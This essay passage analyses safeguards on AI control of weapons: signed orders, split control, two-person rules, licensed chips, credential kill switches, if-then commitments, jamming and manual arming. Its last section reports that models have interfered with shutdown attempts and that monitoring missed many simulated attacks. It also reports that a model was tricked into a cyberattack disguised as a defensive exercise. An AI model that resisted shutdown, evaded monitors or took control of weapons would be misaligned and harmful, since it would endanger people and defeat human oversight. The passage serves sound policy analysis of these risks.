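**Authenticated orders** carry a cryptographic signature, which the commander's system creates with a secret key. The weapon checks the signature and ignores any order that fails. A hacker or an AI that breaks into the network and sends messages can't fire the weapon without the key. The check can't detect a reckless order from the real commander. It also can't detect a stolen key, so the systems that hold the keys need strong protection too.

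Limiting how many weapons each AI system controls reduces what an attacker gains by taking one over. Someone who takes over a system that controls 1,000 drones has all of them, but if the drones are divided equally among 20 separate systems, taking over one gives the attacker only 50, or 5% of the force. This works only if the systems don't share a weakness. If all 20 run the same software, an attack that works on one will probably work on the others, so the armed force needs to buy and maintain different software.

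**Checks on orders from the top** require a second official to sign an order before the weapons will act on it, or let people or systems further down refuse an order on narrow grounds, such as that it is illegal. Of the three safeguards, only this one addresses a terrible order from a genuine commander.

Commanders have good reason to want the first two safeguards, which keep other people from taking control of their forces. The third restricts the commanders themselves, and Torges points out that they usually have to agree to it. It also delays some valid orders, which would matter in a fight that lasts minutes. If each official is unreachable 5% of the time, requiring two independent signatures instead of one raises the share of valid orders delayed from 5% to 9.75%.

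Another problem with automated refusal is that somebody has to decide in advance which orders the software will reject. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared hidden limits in future models, and it is unlikely to welcome a model that could refuse a general's orders. It might accept a list of prohibitions written by its own lawyers, but the same officials could then change the list. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is also a weak precedent, because in the United States it applies to the crews who launch missiles but not to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

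These safeguards allow weapons access instead of making it a reason to switch a system off, and they are meant to keep one failure from becoming a disaster. Their main advantage is that the weapon rejects a forged order automatically, so nobody has to notice it in time.

### Chips that need permission to run

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an AI chip that would run only with a valid "operating license", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains. A regulator with the power to issue these licences could stop an AI system by refusing to renew the ones for its chips.

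According to Axios, versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips included the mechanism, or buyers could get unlicensed ones elsewhere. Chips already in use would pose a similar problem for years.

For weapons access, the larger difficulty is that a chip can't detect what its outputs control. The same calculations could produce coordinates for a launcher or an address for a delivery. Cancelling the licence would also stop everything else the chips were doing. A small vision model on a drone's cheap on-board computer might never need an advanced chip. Licensing seems better suited to Schmidt's worries about self-improvement and self-copying, which are likely to involve large data centres.

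A more precise approach is to cancel the AI's credentials for the weapon. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells businesses a product called Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs to continue. An armed force could use the same method to disconnect a model from a launcher while still letting it draft supply orders. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but an armed force would need much stronger evidence than a vendor's assurance before relying on it for a weapons system.

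### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer making such a commitment promises in advance that if its model gains a specified dangerous ability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

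The promise is attractive because people can support it whether they expect such a model next year or in 30 years. If the ability never appears, the developer has lost little. The developer also makes the decision before it has a valuable product waiting for release.

Developers' published safety frameworks are largely voluntary commitments, and their record is mixed. OpenAI paused work in 2026, but Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Voluntary promises are least reliable when keeping them becomes expensive. They also rely on tests, which a model may detect.

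Weapons access needs a different trigger for withdrawing a model, based on how people use it. A developer could promise to withdraw its model if a customer let it fire weapons without approval, but if the model ran on a US military network, the developer probably could not detect that or shut the model down.

An armed force could make a more useful commitment, one it could measure and act on. For example, it could promise that a unit will stop attacking targets nominated by software if its reviewers catch fewer than nine in ten errors planted in a target list during an exercise, and won't resume until they improve. Schiff's bill would permit tests of whether operators have time to reject recommendations, but it wouldn't require them.

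A commander in a war would be tempted to ignore the promise, particularly with hundreds of targets waiting. Congress could make that harder by requiring a notice whenever a unit suspended the rule, as it already does for waivers of Directive 3000.09. Someone outside the unit would then know about the suspension, though the commander could still go ahead with it.

### The enemy's use of the off switch

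David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that if a weapon has an off switch, an adversary will "try very hard to push the button themselves". Authenticating orders makes a shutdown command hard to forge, but it can't stop an adversary from jamming the radio link.

Designers therefore have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. Jamming can disable a weapon designed to stop, or prevent the owner from recalling one designed to continue. As a compromise, Schiff's bill would let a drone that loses contact attack targets that a person selected earlier. That would work against a bridge but badly against launchers that move every few hours, and the need to attack such mobile targets is a large part of the military case for autonomy.

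Danks prefers that a person assess the weapon and the situation before launch and decide whether to send it, knowing that there may be no way to recall it. The enemy then has no shutdown link to attack. But the person can only act on what they know at launch, and a school bus may drive into the area while a drone circles for hours. Danks acknowledges this problem with weapons that linger. A timer would help, because a drone set to stop searching after 20 minutes doesn't need a radio link to do so.

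An enemy can also exploit an autonomous weapon without touching any switch. Danks gives the example of tape on a stop sign, which can make a self-driving car read the sign as a speed limit. An enemy who found a similar trick might make a drone attack the wrong vehicle, and the drone's owner would then badly want a way to stop it.

### Switching off in the middle of a battle

Switching off a faulty weapon can kill more people than leaving it on. Suppose an automatic gun on a ship stops 19 of 20 incoming missiles, while the crew could stop only 12 by hand. During the attack, an officer learns that the gun sometimes mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles. Switching to manual control would let seven more missiles through, so the officer should probably wait until the attack is over unless a friendly aircraft is nearby.

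A drone searching a road for launchers is a different case. Recalling it might let a launcher escape that could later kill someone, but usually nobody depends on the drone for protection in the next few minutes. Requiring immediate shutdown in every case would be too strict for the gun, but always waiting for the battle to end would be too lax for the drone.

The Senate committee's requirement for manual control could make shutdown less dangerous, but only if people remain good at doing the work themselves. A crew that has watched the automatic system for three years may stop fewer than 12 missiles. The committee seems aware of this problem, because its draft, U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section on assessing how AI affects the skills troops retain. Regular practice without the AI would keep the off switch usable, though it would take training time.

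### Rivals that may not stop

Coons and Reed want stricter oversight, but they also warn that China and Russia are rapidly adding AI to their armed forces. In a summary of their bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), they write that failing to match them "risks ceding decisive military advantage". Torges agrees that a country may feel forced to automate once its enemy has done so. Their argument is Schmidt's objection about competition, applied to armies.

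The objection is strongest against a ban that only one side obeys. If one country's drones need approval and the other's don't, the first may lose fights where seconds matter. But a country doesn't have to copy every weapon it faces, and could answer autonomous drones with jamming or better air defences.

Some limits also reduce military power very little. Signed orders and limits on reach make it harder for an enemy to hijack a force, so a country has reason to adopt them whatever its rivals do. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launch is similar. Testing target reviewers takes time and money, but it could also keep a force from wasting missiles on the wrong buildings. Limits on when a drone may fire are the hardest for a country to adopt alone, and the Geneva talks have yet to produce a binding agreement on them.

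### Access that an AI takes

Most of these proposals assume that a person connects the AI to the weapon, but a sufficiently capable AI might hack into the weapon itself. *If you are worried about dangerous AI*, an undated blog post, points out that remote-controlled weapons would then be as dangerous as autonomous ones. For example, an AI that took over an armed drone steered by a pilot over radio would have direct access to a weapon, even if the drone had no AI on board.

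AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks. In November 2025, according to the Modern War Institute, a leading developer disclosed a cyberattack on about 30 organisations. AI carried out most of the attack, and people made only a handful of decisions. A state-linked actor had got the model to take part by disguising the attack as an authorised defensive exercise.

Seven months later, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned about what the most advanced models might do within months. The warning followed a controlled test in which a model exploited a series of weaknesses across simulated company networks.

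Neither the attack nor the test shows that a model could seize a real weapon, or would try to on its own initiative. A missile battery, unlike a company network, may have no connection to the internet. But an armed force that connects more weapons to its networks can no longer assume that only skilled human teams could break into them.

Such an attempt might be hard to notice. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials for each. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight in all ten trials. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. If an AI had spread across many computers, switching off one of them would not stop it.

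*If you are worried about dangerous AI* proposes an international ban on remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. Few armed forces would accept that, since they already depend on remotely piloted drones. The post's more realistic fallback is to require people to arm weapons by hand, and to make weapons harder to operate from a distance the more destructive they are. For a missile battery, this could mean a key that a soldier has to turn on the launcher. Nobody could turn the key by hacking the network, though the soldier could still be acting on bad advice from a computer.
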